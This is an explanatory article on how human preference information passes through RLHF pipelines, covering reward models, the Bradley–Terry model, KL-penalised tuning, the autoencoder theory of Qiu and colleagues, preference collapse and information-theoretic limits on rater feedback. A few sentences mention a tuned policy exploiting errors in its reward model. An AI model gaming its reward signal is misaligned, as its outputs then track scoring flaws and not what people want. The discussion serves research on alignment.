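# How information flows through alignment pipelines, from human feedback to reward model to tuned language model

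## The three-stage pipeline and the terms needed to follow information through it

Developers first train a large language model on a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, which is a different skill from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and an entry about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model with further training, gave his name and dates in office and stopped.

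Much of that further training relies on human judgement, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. What people want reaches the language model only through their choices, then the scores, then the training algorithm, and some of it can be lost at each step.

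The method took its modern form in video games and robot simulators. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better, a judgment that took three to five seconds. They fitted a network to the answers and used its output as the reward for training a software agent. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. Five years later OpenAI applied the idea to its language model GPT-3 and called the tuned models InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT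 recipe became the standard one.

### What leaves each stage and enters the next

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that people wrote. OpenAI had about 13,000 training prompts for this. The model learns to predict the next token, much as it did on web text, and can then respond in the expected form. The rest of the pipeline reuses this fine-tuned model in several ways. It generates most of the responses that raters will compare. It becomes the starting point of the reward model when its output layer is replaced with one that produces a single number. It is also the starting point of the policy, the model that the last stage tunes. A frozen copy serves as the reference model, and the last stage penalizes the policy for departing from it.

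The second stage takes in sampled responses and human judgements of them. A comparison is a rater's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. To collect comparisons quickly, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The stage passes on only the reward model, not the comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and theirs was a network with 6 billion parameters.

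In the third stage, the policy writes responses to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. The preferences that raters expressed in their comparisons reach the policy as one number per response. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in updates on pretraining text, which contain no information from the raters, to keep performance on public benchmarks from falling.

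Names for this pipeline vary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call it "two-stage RLHF" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, because they count only fitting the reward model and tuning the policy.

### How current pipelines repeat and mix the stages

Few developers of leading models now run the three stages once and in order. Lambert traces the change through published recipes. Llama 2 went through five RLHF steps. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million mostly synthetic demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then a small reinforcement learning run on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. By 2026 several laboratories were training specialist models and merging them by distillation, in which a student model writes text and is trained to match the specialists' token probabilities. Kimi K3 used nine specialists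 and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten.

Two recent reports show how much pipelines vary. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model small enough for consumer hardware, trained by combining reinforcement learning with distillation from a larger model, which evaluated the smaller model's output distribution step by step. The report found that this stage consistently improved the reinforcement learning that followed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with no reward model. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data has an unambiguous programmatic check, according to the report, so the pipeline didn't need a learned scorer, whose noise might dominate the training signal. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, accommodates such variation by treating stages as functions that a pipeline has to perform, which real systems may merge, interleave or repeat.

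The three-stage account therefore describes one component, the one through which people's comparisons still enter. Lambert places this component between imitation of demonstrations and training on checkable tasks, and assigns to it the subtle preferences, especially about style, that are hard to quantify and that no program can verify.

### The formulas

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the quality of the responses. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

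P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues point to the Elo ratings of chess as an analogy: the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Equal rewards give even odds, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Christiano and colleagues doubted the near certainty, since people make slips however obvious the answer, and in their own fit they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

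The reward model is a network whose scores stand in for the hidden rewards. Its training minimises

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and the average runs over the comparisons. The loss is small when the network gave the preferred response a much higher score, and large when it confidently had the order wrong. This is maximum likelihood: of all the scoring functions that the network can represent, training looks for the one that makes the observed choices most probable.

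Both formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every response leaves them unchanged, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues note. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the arbitrary constant by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

The third stage could simply maximise the average score. In practice that invites trouble, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in and a policy with full freedom will drift towards responses that exploit its errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The charge uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

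KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over y of π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same for the reference model. The objective is

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the average taken over the policy's own responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (Liu and colleagues write τ for it and use β for the reliability of a rater, a clash of notation that runs through the literature.)

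This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, which the notation can now leave out, let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the best policy. Under π⋆, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a constant to all the rewards changes Z but not π⋆, so it does not matter for tuning that the comparisons could not determine this constant.

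The scale of the rewards matters because doubling every reward has the same effect on π⋆ as halving β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters' consistency sets this scale, because raters who agree more often produce wider gaps between the fitted rewards. A more consistent group of raters therefore moves the policy further when β is held fixed.

No training run computes π⋆ directly, because the sum Z ranges over every possible response. Algorithms such as PPO approach the optimum only through samples. The formula describes where tuning would end if it worked perfectly.

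### Three responses, A, B and C

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the model is less likely to produce the responses that raters prefer. A rater comparing A with B, or B with C, picks the better one with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A rater comparing A with C picks C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

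These gaps are realistic. The raters who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same gap, two Bradley–Terry raters would agree that often when each picked the better response about 84% of the time. That lies between the two figures above. Real pairs have different gaps, so this is only a rough check.

Tuning the policy with β = 1 multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum Z, about 2.79, gives the tuned probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The table also shows results for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

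| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Tuned, β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Tuned, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

Natural logarithms give results in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Moving from the reference model to the β = 1 policy raises average reward by 0.65 and takes 0.32 nats. Moving on to β = 0.5 raises it by another 0.41 but takes another 0.59 nats, so each unit of added reward takes more nats as the policy moves away from the reference model.

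Always giving C, the best response, would get a reward of 2, but that policy has a KL divergence of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 nats from the reference model, so at β = 1 it scores only 0.39 on the objective. The unchanged reference model scores 0.70, and the optimal policy scores log Z ≈ 1.03. The tuned policy still gives A, the worst response, 18% of the time because that maximises the objective, not because the optimiser failed.

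### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides units for measuring the information that passes between the stages. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 bits for an outcome that is certain.

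If a rater comparing A with B has a 0.73 probability of choosing B, the label has an entropy of about 0.84 bits. For A against C, where the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, the entropy is 0.53 bits because the label is easier to guess. An observation cannot remove more uncertainty about something else than its own entropy, so for an engineer who expects B with probability 0.73, the first label can carry at most 0.84 bits about the rewards.

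That is a ceiling, and a noisy rater stays well below it. Someone who already knew that the rewards were 0 and 1 would face the same odds of 0.73 to 0.27 and would learn nothing about the rewards from the answer. For that person all 0.84 bits are noise. Mutual information makes the subtraction. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(rewards; label) = H(label) − H(label | rewards),

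where H stands for entropy and the last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the rewards are known.

Suppose an engineer knows that the rewards of A and B differ by one point but has no idea which is higher. To the engineer, both labels are equally likely, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If the engineer knew both rewards, 0.84 bits of entropy would remain, so the label conveys 0.16 bits about which response has the higher reward. With a gap of two points, it would convey 0.47 bits.

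The rater can thus be seen as a noisy channel, like a telephone line. The true order goes in, and a label that is wrong 27% of the time comes out. A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it can pass on per use, across all possible mixes of inputs. For a channel that flips a yes or no at a fixed rate, an even mix achieves this maximum, so the 0.16 bits just calculated is also the capacity for pairs with a one-point gap. Six independent labels cannot fully settle which response is better, because six times 0.16 is less than 1 bit, and no finite number of labels can make the answer certain.

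The figure of 0.84 bits also appears when fitting the reward model. Suppose a very large number of raters compare A with B and split 73 to 27 in favor of A. A reward model that puts the gap at 1 has an average loss of 0.58 nats, or 0.84 bits. A model that puts the gap at 3 also ranks A above B, but its loss is 0.86 nats because it assigns too little probability to the 27% of comparisons that went the other way. No model can get below 0.58 nats on these comparisons, so the raters' noise sets a floor on the loss. A loss near that floor is only weak evidence of how the model will do on responses that nobody compared.

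The last basic term is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Processing a signal without new input cannot increase the information it carries about its source. In the pipeline, the rewards in people's heads produce labels, the labels produce a reward model, and the reward model produces a policy. If a single label carried 0.16 bits about the order of A and B, no training method can extract more than 0.16 bits about that order from it.

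The condition "with no new input" matters because pretraining text contains a lot of evidence about what people like, and the demonstrations add more. A tuned policy can therefore match human preferences far better than its comparisons alone could explain. The inequality limits what the comparisons add to that evidence. It also measures the amount of information without regard to its importance. A reward model that confuses a good answer with a dangerous one may lose the same amount of information as one that confuses two near-identical paraphrases.

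### Information topology

The inequality applies along a route, so using it requires knowing a training method's routes. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, call these the method's information topology, which they define as the layout of the information flow in the algorithmic process. In RLHF, preference information first condenses into a reward model, and the training signal from the reward model then shapes a language model.

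The term covers both the large-scale routes between stages and the small-scale structure of the comparison data, such as whether the responses were sampled independently or branch off from shared openings. Two datasets with the same number of labels can differ in this structure even when the training code is the same.

Qiu and colleagues argue that most alternatives to RLHF leave the large-scale topology unchanged. Replacing human raters with AI raters changes the source of the feedback, and developers justify this by showing that the AI's judgements are close to people's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the policy on comparisons with a single loss and has no separate reward model, but it implements the closed-form optimum π⋆ for the same data. Results about the standard pipeline should therefore apply to both.

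For DPO, the argument holds exactly at the optimum but is weaker away from it. Liu and colleagues cite work in which the two methods perform differently when data and models are limited. AI raters bring knowledge from their own training, so pipelines with the same layout do not necessarily carry the same content.

Some changes do alter the layout. Reinforcement learning on programmatic checks, as in Mellum 2, uses no comparisons, so no rater's judgement reaches the policy through that stage. Adding a loop also changes the layout. Christiano and colleagues ran a continuous loop in which raters compared examples of the agent's latest behaviour, their choices updated the reward model, and the updated rewards went back to the agent. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their second and third stages could also repeat, with new comparisons collected on the current best policy, but most of their comparison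 data came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

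## The pipeline as an autoencoder of human preferences

The data processing inequality limits how much information a pipeline can carry, but it doesn't specify what a perfect pipeline would produce. Qiu and colleagues address this in a theory, first posted in 2024 and published at ACL in 2025, that describes RLHF as an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses an input into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code. In RLHF, the input is a distribution of human preferences, the code is the reward model, and the rebuilt version is the behaviour of the tuned language model. The pipeline succeeds if the distribution of the model's behaviour matches the distribution of human preferences.

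The analogy is limited because an ordinary autoencoder trains both halves together to reduce the difference between input and output. In RLHF, developers can't measure that difference because they don't observe the input, and they usually finish the reward model before tuning the language model against it. The output can therefore match the input only because of the properties of each stage, and Qiu and colleagues set out to prove when those properties produce a match.

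### From an ideal person to a tuned model

Fix one prompt. The theory begins with p_H(y), the probability that an idealised person, whose behaviour agrees perfectly with collective human preferences, would give response y. A reward r_H follows from it through

p_H(y) = exp(r_H(y)/s) / [sum over all y′ of exp(r_H(y′)/s)].

When the noise scale s is small, the ideal person almost always gives the best response. With s = 1 and the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from the A/B/C example, the ideal person gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

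Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r_H(y) = s log p_H(y) + a constant. The rewards therefore contain the same information as the distribution. The compression happens later, when a limited set of judgements represents the whole reward function.

A rater looks at two responses and reports a number δ, an estimate of how much better the first one is. In the theory δ follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with its centre at the true reward difference and a width set by s. Most datasets keep only the sign of δ, which gives the Bradley–Terry model again:

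P(A over B) = σ((r_H(A) − r_H(B))/s) = p_H(A) / [p_H(A) + p_H(B)].

The rater thus chooses between two responses in proportion to how likely the ideal person would be to give each one. In the example, the ideal person would give C with probability 0.67 and A with probability 0.09, which produces the 88% preference for C over A.

The reward model r_RM is an estimate of r_H from the dataset. A different batch of raters would have produced a different estimate, so Qiu and colleagues treat the model's scores as random variables. The last object is p_LM, the distribution of the tuned language model. Qiu and colleagues call the learning process a mirror image of the process that generates the data. People go from a distribution to rewards to judgements, and developers reverse these steps.

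### Theorem 3.1 and why it follows

The central result, Theorem 3.1, has two conditions. The first concerns the encoder. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the variance of r_RM(y₁) given r_RM(y₂) must go to zero, even for the pair of responses where it is largest. Once someone knows the score of one response, in other words, no doubt remains about the score of any other. (The condition fixes one score because comparisons identify only differences.)

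The second condition concerns the decoder. Tuning must find the distribution that maximises

average of r_RM(y) + β H(p_LM),

where H is the entropy of the model's responses. If both conditions hold, differences between the reward model's scores converge to the true differences, and p_LM converges to p_H.

The first half of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with variance V has probability at most V/ε² of lying ε or more from its mean. As the variance of a score difference approaches zero, so does the probability that it lies ε or more from its mean, for any fixed ε > 0. If that mean is the true difference, the score difference converges in probability to the true difference.

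The second half uses the closed form of the optimum, which is proportional to exp(r_RM(y)/β). When every score lies within ε of the true reward, each probability is off by at most a factor of exp(2ε/β). Half of the exponent comes from the response's own score and half from the sum that normalises the probabilities. A weak entropy term (small β) therefore makes the decoder far more sensitive to flaws in the code. At β = 1, errors of 0.1 in the scores change a probability by at most about 22%, while at β = 0.02 the same errors can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000.

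### Is there one distribution to reconstruct?

Qiu and colleagues leave how to determine p_H to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective ones. They say their analysis does not rely on the specifics, but it does assume that such a distribution exists. Suppose that a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds of them then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, since A's reward would have to exceed itself. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, and the decoder returns a uniform distribution, which matches none of the raters' preferences.

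One solution is to drop the assumption that a reward underlies preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from a general preference oracle, which gives the probability that one response beats another and allows preferences to be cyclic. But the target of tuning then needs another definition, because there is no reward to exponentiate.

*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) makes a narrower claim instead. It uses "true human preference" to mean the distribution of preferred responses that an annotator defines, explicitly not a preference that all humans share. Such a distribution surely exists, but it also depends on what the annotator saw. If raters compare pairs drawn from the example's reference model, about 35% of the winners are A, 34% are B and 30% are C. A is the worst response, but it is the most common winner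 because the reference model produces it so often.

The definition of p_H also equates how people judge responses with how an ideal person would write them. Qiu and colleagues call this a straightforward generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model, but it is a strong assumption for text. Suppose B has ten equally good wordings, while A and C have one each. The raters' odds for any pair stay the same, but the ideal person's probability of giving some version of B rises from 0.24 to 0.76 only because B can be phrased in more ways.

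### Does the noise average out?

With a gap of six points and s = 1, a logistic rater picks the worse response about once in 400 comparisons. If raters instead answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the better response wins only 95% of the comparisons. As comparisons are added, a plain Bradley–Terry fit then converges to a gap of 2.9 points instead of 6. With that gap, the decoder makes the better response 18 times as likely as the worse one, whereas the ideal person would give it 403 times as often.

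Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a milder mismatch, which is that raters usually give only a whole number or a choice. The theory treats these as rounded values of δ, and the model applies better when the rating scale is finer.

### Does more data remove the uncertainty?

Under the theory's assumptions, the appendix shows that the variance remaining after k independent judgements of a single pair of responses falls in proportion to 1/k, with an upper bound of about 3s²/k. At s = 1, about 300 judgements reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of a point.

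But the condition covers every pair, and Qiu and colleagues assume that the possible responses vastly outnumber the comparisons, so raters never see most pairs. The reward model's estimates for those pairs have to come from similar responses, which the paper models with a graph called an induced Bayesian network. The resulting bounds apply to the average over randomly drawn pairs, while Theorem 3.1 needs a bound on the worst pair. With so many possible responses, the average uncertainty can shrink towards zero while some rare responses stay as uncertain as before. This gap matters because tuning searches for responses with unusually high scores.

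Collecting more data of the same kind cannot remove all uncertainty about the reward. Liu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B). Fitting it is then logistic regression on the differences between the features of two responses. If a feature never differs within a pair, the data cannot determine its weight. For example, if every response in the dataset is in English, even a billion comparisons will not show how much people mind an answer in the wrong language.

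Features that always vary together cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues take a running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many language models. When asked whether it knew who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. That label is equally consistent with a preference for correct names, for caution or for longer answers. A dataset can distinguish these preferences only if it also contains pairs in which correctness, caution and length don't all favor the same answer.

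Certainty also does not guarantee correctness, since ten reward models trained on the same flawed data may agree closely and all be wrong. The proof needs the average score difference to equal the true one. Qiu and colleagues meet this requirement by treating the reward model as approximately the correct posterior, which is what an ideal statistician would believe after seeing the data. Much of what could go wrong with a real reward model would make this approximation inaccurate.

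### Two different decoders

The decoder in Theorem 3.1 has an entropy term where standard tuning has the KL penalty. With N possible responses, entropy equals log N minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the theorem describes standard tuning with a reference model that no developer uses, one that assigns every string of text the same probability.

The second half of the proof still holds with a realistic reference model, but the limit becomes the optimum of standard tuning. At β = 1, that optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, while the ideal person's probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both sets of probabilities already assume a perfect reward model, so collecting more comparisons would not reduce the difference.

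In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the entropy decoder by working backward from the result they wanted. They asked which extra term in the objective would make the tuned model reproduce the preference probabilities implied by the reward model. That term must satisfy a differential equation whose solution, apart from less relevant terms, is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, and the average of this quantity is the entropy. They conclude that the KL penalty introduces a bias that even a flawless reward model would not remove.

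In extreme cases, minority preferences almost disappear, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other. Maximising reward with no penalty produces the first response every time. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes β as a temperature, and a low temperature exaggerates small differences, so a weak penalty is almost as bad. With β = 0.01 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the 51–49 split becomes 98–2.

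Xiao and colleagues also measured the mismatch by tuning two models with PPO and computing the KL divergence between each tuned policy and the distribution that the reward model implies. Standard tuning left a divergence of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Their entropy-based version reduced these to 1.57 and 0.68. The reduction agrees with the theory, but most of the divergence remained, whereas an exact optimiser of the right objective would have reached zero. Because the measurement starts from the reward model, it does not assess how well that model represents people.

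The reference model is worth keeping because it contains knowledge about real text that the comparisons do not. If the example also included a million strings of gibberish, each with a reward of −10, the entropy decoder would give each string a tiny probability, but together they would take 80% of the total. A reference model trained on real text gives gibberish almost no probability to begin with. Xiao and colleagues themselves had to restrict their method to responses that resemble natural language to get around a numerical difficulty.

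Whether a developer should want p_H depends on why raters disagree. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that gives only the majority view would mislead it. When raters disagree about an arithmetic sum, the disagreement is error, and a model that matched their choices would get the sum wrong as often as they misjudge it. The Bradley–Terry model has a single noise term for both kinds of disagreement, so the decoder cannot treat them differently.

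### Does tuning get there, and did anyone check?

Theorem 3.1 requires the optimal distribution, which PPO only approaches. Stopping tuning early can reduce collapse, but it doesn't change the distribution that tuning moves toward. Xiao and colleagues interpret public remarks by OpenAI's John Schulman as a sign that OpenAI stopped early.

The experiments in Qiu and colleagues do not test the theorem. They compare two ways of arranging the preference data, using GPT-4 in place of human raters and ordinary PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02 for tuning. With that coefficient, the optimal model in the A/B/C example would give C almost every time. The outcome measures are win rates, again judged by GPT-4, and accuracy on mathematics problems. Neither measures whether the model's distribution matches anybody's preferences. A win rate can even favor the worse match. For example, a model that always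 gave C would win 59% of comparisons against one that reproduced p_H exactly.

### The constants

Qiu and colleagues use the letter β for both the ideal person and the decoder. They define p_H as proportional to exp(β × reward), so β there is 1/s. In the decoder, β multiplies the entropy, and the appendix correctly gives the optimum as proportional to exp(reward/β). The two expressions agree only when β = 1. At β = 2, with a perfect reward model, the ideal person would give A, B and C with probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, while the decoder would give them with probabilities of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51.

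The distribution of the judgement δ has a similar problem. Its mean is β times the reward difference in the main text, but the reward difference itself in an appendix lemma. Only the lemma's version, which the formulas above follow, gives the Bradley–Terry odds for every value of β. These problems look like notation errors, and setting the entropy weight to s fixes the theorem.

After the repair a developer still has to know how sharp the target should be, and here a related theory is useful. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) posits a target language model π* and assumes that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

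π*(a)^γ / [π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ].

The reward is then γ log π*, and the decoder divides by γ, so the constants cancel. In practice the developer picks γ, typically between 0 and 1. The comparisons cannot determine γ, because target probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 with γ = 1 predict the same rater choices as target probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 with γ = 0.5.

The table collects the targets that have come up so far, all for the same raters.

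| What "matching human preferences" could mean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal person in Theorem 3.1, s = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| The target in *Beyond RLHF*, γ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| The optimum of standard tuning, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Winners among pairs from the reference model | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

### Other descriptions of the whole pipeline

*Beyond RLHF* argues that most guarantees for RLHF are tautological because they prove that training converges to the optimum of the RLHF objective. It also argues that the penalty should fade as data grows, but that the optimum then becomes a model that always gives the same answer, while keeping the penalty holds back learning. Theorem 3.1 avoids the tautology because its target does not depend on the objective, but it requires a decoder that nobody had been using. *Beyond RLHF* likewise corrects the standard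 objective by adding an entropy term. Its agreement with Qiu and colleagues and with Xiao and colleagues is less impressive than it seems, since all three start by assuming that the right distribution is an exponential of the reward.

What *Beyond RLHF* adds is a rate. For a policy fitted directly to n comparisons, it proves that with probability at least 1 − q

average KL(π* ‖ fitted policy) ≤ constant × (C/γ²) × log(M/q) / n,

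where M is the number of candidate policies. The coefficient C compares the errors on responses that the target model would give with the errors on responses that raters actually saw. If the raters saw only mediocre answers, C may be huge, and the bound promises little until n is huge as well. The autoencoder theory buries this dependence in its first condition. The bound has its own strong premises, among them that π* is one of the candidates and that the penalty is switched off.

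Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, defend the standard decoder. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about good text and exp(reward/β) as evidence, which makes the optimum a posterior. On this view, the reference model's influence is legitimate information, whereas Xiao and colleagues consider it bias. Which view is right depends on the prompt. A reference model has learned a great deal about grammar, but its tendency to favour one political opinion is hardly evidence of what people prefer.

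The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the search for a policy that matches it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) classifies alignment methods by these two parts, and notes that KL-penalised tuning minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to its target. Reverse KL penalises a policy only mildly for omitting responses that the target includes. In the example, a policy that gives only C has a reverse KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the standard target, whereas the forward KL divergence is infinite because the policy never gives A or B. A policy whose tuning stops before the optimum can therefore lose much of its variety while scoring only modestly worse on the objective.

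*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) concentrates on the encoder, modeling every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options in which a person is exponentially more likely to pick an option with a higher reward. A comparison is a choice between two responses, and a demonstration is a choice among all the responses the person could have written. With s = 1, the probabilities for demonstrations are exactly p_H. This formalism includes the demonstrations of the first training stage, which the autoencoder theory leaves out. It also explains γ: if people are more careful when they write than when they compare, their demonstrations are more sharply concentrated on good responses, and γ is the ratio of the two degrees of care. A developer could in principle estimate γ, instead of guessing it, by collecting both kinds of feedback on the same prompts.

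*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) is the most useful guide to practical failures. It sorts problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. It also separates problems that better RLHF might solve from those that need a different approach. Many of the problems correspond to a premise of Theorem 3.1. For instance, raters who err systematically violate the assumption about noise, and a policy that exploits the reward model produces responses for which the uncertainty never vanished. The paper distinguishes causes that the theory combines into a single variance, but it offers no way to calculate how an error at one stage grows or shrinks at the next.

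Liu and colleagues translate RLHF into the terms of ordinary statistics. The prompt becomes a covariate, the reward a latent utility, and the KL penalty a form of regularisation, the standard way to keep a model from fitting noise. Statisticians have long studied noisy comparisons, including how to choose which pairs to ask about and how to put an error bar on an estimate. In the usual pipeline, the reward model passes on a single score with no error bar, so policy training cannot separate a response that many raters liked from one whose high score is a guess.

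## How much a human judgement conveys

The guesswork in a reward score starts with the labels. To produce one, a rater has to work out which response is better and then record the verdict, and information can go missing at either point. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models this as a chain of two noisy steps:

U → H → Y.

Here U is what the person wants, H is the judgement they form, and Y is the feedback that reaches the developer, all within a context S such as the prompt. Suppose someone wants a correct answer to a tax question. Without looking up the rule, they decide that the more confident of two answers is correct and click on it. If they are wrong, information was lost between U and H, but the click recorded H perfectly. If they had looked up the rule and then clicked the wrong button, information would have been lost between H and Y.

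Cao gives each step a capacity, which, unlike Shannon's, depends on how common each want is. The label depends on what the person wants only through the judgement, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(U; Y | S) ≤ the smaller of I(U; H | S) and I(H; Y | S).

The step with the lower capacity limits how much information a judgement conveys. A rater who thinks hard but has only two buttons to choose from can pass on at most 1 bit. Offering a hundred boxes instead gains little if the rater only glanced at the answers. Cao expects the first step, the rater's thinking, to be the usual bottleneck, citing cognitive science research on how people simplify problems. The paper, by a single independent author, is purely theoretical and does not measure the capacity of either step.

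### From a limit on bits to a limit on errors

Fano's inequality turns the limit on information into a minimum error rate. Suppose the target is one of M equally likely possibilities, and a system guesses which one after seeing the label. Let e be the chance that the guess is wrong. Someone who sees the guess still needs to know whether it is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, they also need to know which other target was the true one, which takes at most log₂ M bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + e log₂ M. But the label removed at most C bits from the original log₂ M, so at least log₂ M − C bits remain. Putting the two together gives

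e ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 targets, log₂ M is 10. The error rate is then at least 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 with a capacity of 1 bit, and at least 0.4 with 5 bits. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 would require at least 8 bits.

These figures use 0–1 loss, which counts every wrong guess as a complete failure. Cao's general formula multiplies the floor by the smallest loss that a wrong guess can cause. Suppose the system must put nine responses in the correct order, and the loss is the share of the 36 pairs that it puts the wrong way round. There are 362,880 possible orders, but a wrong order may differ from the correct one in only one pair, so the smallest loss is 1/36. The floor for 1 bit then drops to about 0.025. Blind guessing gets half the pairs wrong on average, so the theorem rules out very little here.

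The assumption of equally likely targets matters too. If pretraining has already narrowed 1,024 possibilities to four, the floor for 1 bit is zero.

### Can more labels get below the floor?

Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the error below this floor, because the formula does not include the size of the dataset. The size is absent because each of the m labels in Cao's dataset belongs to a different, independent target. The system therefore has only one label for the target it has to guess, and the other labels contain no information about that target.

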